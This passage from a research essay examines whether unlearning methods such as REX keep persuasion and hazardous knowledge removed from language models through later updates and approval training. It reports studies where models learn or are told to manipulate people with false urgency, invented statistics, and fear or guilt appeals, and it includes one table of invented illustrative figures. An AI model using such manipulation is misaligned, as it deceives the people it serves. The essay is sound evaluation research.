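A developer who waits until after approval training to remove persuasion knowledge can see what that training taught the model. If raters rewarded invented statistics or false urgency, the developer can build the forget set from the model's own replies instead of guessing what it will learn. Tang and Khanna almost eliminated false agreement in finished models, which supports this approach, but ten examples brought the habit back, which shows its main weakness.

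A removal that only hid the habit would fail at the next update, when the same raters reward the same persuasion tactics again. An auditor can check for this before release by briefly training a copy of the model on rater approval and giving the same training to a model that never had the habit, if one exists. If the unlearned model picks up the habit much faster, the removal only hid it.

### With every update

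A developer could repeat the unlearning after each update, but every repetition risks further damage to the model. REX (Relocating into Removable Experts), a method that Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) propose in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tries to make the removal last by changing where the model stores the unwanted knowledge. It applies to mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many small networks called experts. A component called the router picks a few of these for each token. REX has four steps:

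1. Find the experts that text on the unwanted topic uses much more than general text does. Copy them to make the removable experts, and weaken the originals.
2. Train on both kinds of text. Apart from the router, text on the topic changes only the removable experts. General text changes only the original experts, with the removable ones switched off.
3. Cut out the removable experts, then apply a light round of RMU to what remains.
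4. At each later update, put the removable experts back, train the whole model, and cut them out again before release.

The idea is close to selective gradient masking, but it works on a model that has finished pretraining. *Safin-1.5* (2026), a report from the Safin Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, applies it to hazardous biology and cybersecurity in a model with 35 billion parameters. The team further trained three versions of the model on the same 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data. The table shows their accuracy on WMDP's multiple-choice questions, where guessing gives 25%. The original model scored 82.6% on biology and 58.3% on cybersecurity.

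| Method | Biology, before → after update | Cybersecurity, before → after update | Biology removal kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU on the original model | 56.9% → 81.7% | 32.7% → 47.2% | 3.4% |
| REX, training the cut model | 36.2% → 64.0% | 29.5% → 41.8% | 40.0% |
| REX, training the whole model and cutting again | 36.2% → 40.8% | 29.5% → 32.5% | 90.0% |

The last column is

(original score − score after update) / (original score − score before update).

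Both REX versions start from the same cut model, so the difference between 40% and 90% comes from putting the experts back for training. Much of what the update would have restored apparently went into the removable experts and was removed with them.

### How far to trust the REX results

Results varied across the three models Jin and colleagues tested. After the same amount of training, the biology score rose from 32.4% to 42.8% on Qwen3.5, but from 29.6% to 55.0% on Intern-S2. RMU still did much worse on Intern-S2, where the score ended at 82.0%.

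A control experiment supports the proposed mechanism. Cutting the removable experts from Intern-S2 lowered its biology score from 79.4% to 64.3%, while cutting the same number of randomly chosen original experts lowered it only to 78.9%. However, 64.3% is still high, and the round of RMU produced the rest of the initial drop, so much of the knowledge had never moved into the removable experts.

The share of a removal that a model keeps can also make a method look effective when it removed very little, so an auditor needs to see the scores as well. On Qwen3.5, NPO lowered the biology score only from 83.2% to 76.4%, and the update left it at 76.0%. By the formula, NPO kept 106% of its removal.

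Both papers come from the same laboratory and rely on multiple-choice tests. Jin and colleagues also took life-science text out of the update, so the training contained little of the subject they had removed. The Safin Team put its model through a further round of safety training, selected for making attacks less successful, and the biology score ended at 43.7%. Neither paper tests REX with training on human approval, which would be a much harder test of a removal of persuasion because every reply is an attempt to win a rater's approval.

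In such a test, the developer would have to choose which model the raters see. If they rate the whole model, they may reward its manipulative replies, and some of that training could affect the experts that remain after the cut. If they rate the cut model, the update resembles the one in the middle row of the table, where more than half of the removal was lost. The router might also fail to separate the topic, because a misleading sales pitch uses many of the same words as an honest one.

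REX gives less protection against outsiders, who can train only the cut model. The developer also keeps a complete model, which scored 82.8% on biology after the update. The complete model is useful for authorized researchers, but anyone who stole it would have everything the developer removed from the public version.

### The missing experiment

A developer could test whether removal survives approval training by comparing four models. They would pretrain one model on ordinary text and another on text filtered to remove persuasion, replacing what was removed with other material so that both train for equally long. They would then train one copy of each on the approval of ordinary raters with limited time, and another copy on whether its answers are correct. The questions, the number of training steps and the penalty for moving away from the starting model should be the same for all four,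 and both approval-trained copies should use the same reward model.

Pretraining would use the most compute. Each run in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours, so pretraining two models of that size would take about 40,000.

The main outcome would be the share of wrong answers that raters accept. Wen and colleagues calculated this only on questions that both models in a comparison got wrong, so that one model couldn't look more misleading just because it failed on different questions. The developer should measure this share before training, at several points during it, at the end, and again after an ordinary product update. The invented figures below show what the two approval-trained models might do.

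| Result | Unfiltered: start, middle, end | Filtered: start, middle, end |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | 20%, 28%, 30% | 20%, 20%, 20% |
| Delay | 20%, 28%, 30% | 20%, 21%, 30% |
| No effect | 20%, 28%, 30% | 20%, 28%, 30% |

Prevention and delay look the same until the late rise begins, so the developer should keep training the filtered model well after the unfiltered one has leveled off. Even then, the developer can claim prevention only for training of that length.

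The two models trained on correctness are controls for the effect of training on approval. If raters also accept more of these models' wrong answers as training continues, something other than approval is making the models more convincing. If the filtered model misleads fewer people than the unfiltered one under both kinds of training, removal has weakened the skill in general.

Researchers should also record the share of correct answers that raters accept. If it falls as much as the share of wrong answers they accept, the filtered model has become less convincing whether its answers are right or wrong.

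### How often a model manipulates and how well it succeeds

Tests based on wrong answers to factual questions cover only part of manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* describes a broader test, which used Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 participants. Participants gave an opinion on a public policy, divided an imaginary investment between two funds, or chose between two invented health supplements. Some then talked to a model instructed to use manipulative tactics. Others talked to a model with the same goal but instructions not to deceive, and a control group read cards arguing for one side. Afterwards, participants gave their view again and could back it with real actions, such as giving up part of their bonus.

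In the policy conversations, the model with manipulative instructions used at least one of eight tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% for the model given only the goal. The table shows how many of the participants who began on the opposite side from the model or the cards changed sides.

| Subject | Told to manipulate | Given only the goal | Read cards |
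|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Finance | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Health | 55% | 41% | 46% |

One model used more than three times as much manipulation as the other, but there was no significant difference in how many people changed sides on policy. The two models also did about equally well in finance, but the manipulative instructions helped in health. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of mind, while maligning other groups was associated with more.

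A removal could therefore succeed on one measure and fail on the other. Removing the disposition to manipulate should make a model do it less often when nobody asks, while removing the skill should make it less effective even when someone does. A developer who reports only a drop in fear appeals may have removed a tactic that was already ineffective.

Both measures have weaknesses. The measure of success counts every change of mind, including those produced by honest arguments. The language model that counted the tactics classified 95% of clear cases correctly, but only 57% of difficult ones. Errors on difficult cases matter after approval training, because Williams and colleagues' models learned harmful behavior from borderline conversations that a filter had let through.

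Testing a model in one setting isn't enough either. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (June 2026), Zaman, Nordby and Heiding tested six leading models in 13,590 scenarios and ranked them by how often they manipulated in bargaining, debate, sales, a committee and a resource-sharing game. Across the ten pairs of settings, the average correlation between rankings was 0.055, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. For debate and sales it was −0.54. Correlations based on six models are rough, but none was higher than 0.55, so a good result in debate is little reason to trust a model with sales.

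The pressure that mattered most also differed: in sales it was whether the product was bad enough that telling the truth would lose the sale, and in bargaining it was the penalty for lying. An auditor who tests a sales assistant only on good products could easily miss the problem. An auditor also can't imitate approval training by writing in the prompt that customer satisfaction counts, because Zaman and colleagues found that stating an incentive had little effect unless it changed the actual payoffs.

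### How many answers a test needs

Suppose raters accept 30% of the unfiltered model's wrong answers, and the developer wants to detect a fall to 20%. The number of wrong answers needed from each model is

n = [1.96 · √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here p₁ is 0.30, p₂ is 0.20 and p̄ is their average, 0.25. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so the test will find a difference 5% of the time when there is none. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a fall of this size if it is real, at 80%. The top of the fraction is about 2.93 and the bottom is 0.01, so each model needs about 293 wrong answers. To detect a fall to only 25%, each would need about 1,250.

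The developer has to ask more than 293 questions, because only the ones that both models get wrong count. If each model is wrong 40% of the time, the developer needs about 730 questions if both fail on the same ones and about 1,830 if their failures are unrelated. At three minutes per answer, judging 293 wrong answers from each of four models at three checkpoints would take about 176 hours.

Some raters are more trusting than others, which raises the number again. If each rater judges 20 answers and the correlation between one rater's judgments is 0.05, 293 becomes 293 × (1 + 19 × 0.05), or about 570. The developer should also repeat the training with different random seeds, because adding raters can't show whether the result of one training run was due to chance.

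A test that finds no significant difference doesn't prove a removal held. With 293 independent judgments per model, the margin of error on the difference is about 7 percentage points. A developer who says manipulation hasn't returned should report that margin and the largest return they would accept.

### Results that reassure falsely

A test before further training can favor the wrong method. On Gemma 4, gradient difference gave a biology score of 28.6%, the lowest of any method that left the model usable, and REX gave 33.6%. After the same update, the score was 77.4% with gradient difference and 41.3% with REX.

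Testing without web search is misleading if the product will have it. The auditor should repeat the tests with search on and with a sales manual in the prompt.

An exam on terms such as loss aversion is easy to run, but it doesn't measure how the model affects people. The auditor should have the model negotiate with people and record what they pay.

A damaged model can look safe, and one test of general ability may not reveal the damage. When Jin and colleagues used gradient difference to remove cybersecurity knowledge from Qwen3.5, its score on hazardous questions fell from 57.6% to 36.9%. Its general knowledge score fell only slightly, from 82.4% to 78.6%, but its score on school math problems fell from 85.8% to zero. Jin and colleagues count a method as a failure if it halves the score on any of four general tests. For persuasion, the general tests should include tasks that require honest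 influence, such as helping a patient keep to a course of treatment.

### Removal or better feedback

Removing persuasion knowledge leaves approval training with less of it to reinforce. A developer could also change what the training reinforces by improving the feedback, for example by giving raters more time, hiring experts, checking claims against sources, or asking customers for their rating months later, when they know whether the warranty was worth buying.

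The odds formula shows how the two would combine. In the earlier example of a tactic that rises from 5% to 89%, cutting the starting rate to 0.05% lowered the final rate to 7%. Halving the reward advantage instead would lower it to 39%, and doing both would lower it to 0.6%.

In this example, removal does more than better feedback, but it works only on the tactics that the developer managed to remove. Better feedback can discourage a misleading answer whether it relies on an anchor, an invented statistic or a confident tone, and nobody has to identify the tactic beforehand. Rewarding correctness worked this way for Wen and colleagues. Better feedback also leaves the model able to recognize a scam.

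However, developers often can't check whether advice is correct, and experts miss things too. An accurate reply can also mislead by leaving something out. Better feedback doesn't remove the skill either, so a company deploying the model could still instruct it to manipulate customers. Removal would help in that case if it made the model worse at manipulation even under instruction.

When answers can be checked, I would improve the feedback first, because that addresses the training pressure that brings manipulation back. Removal makes more sense for specialized techniques that the product doesn't need, especially when raters can't tell good advice from bad.
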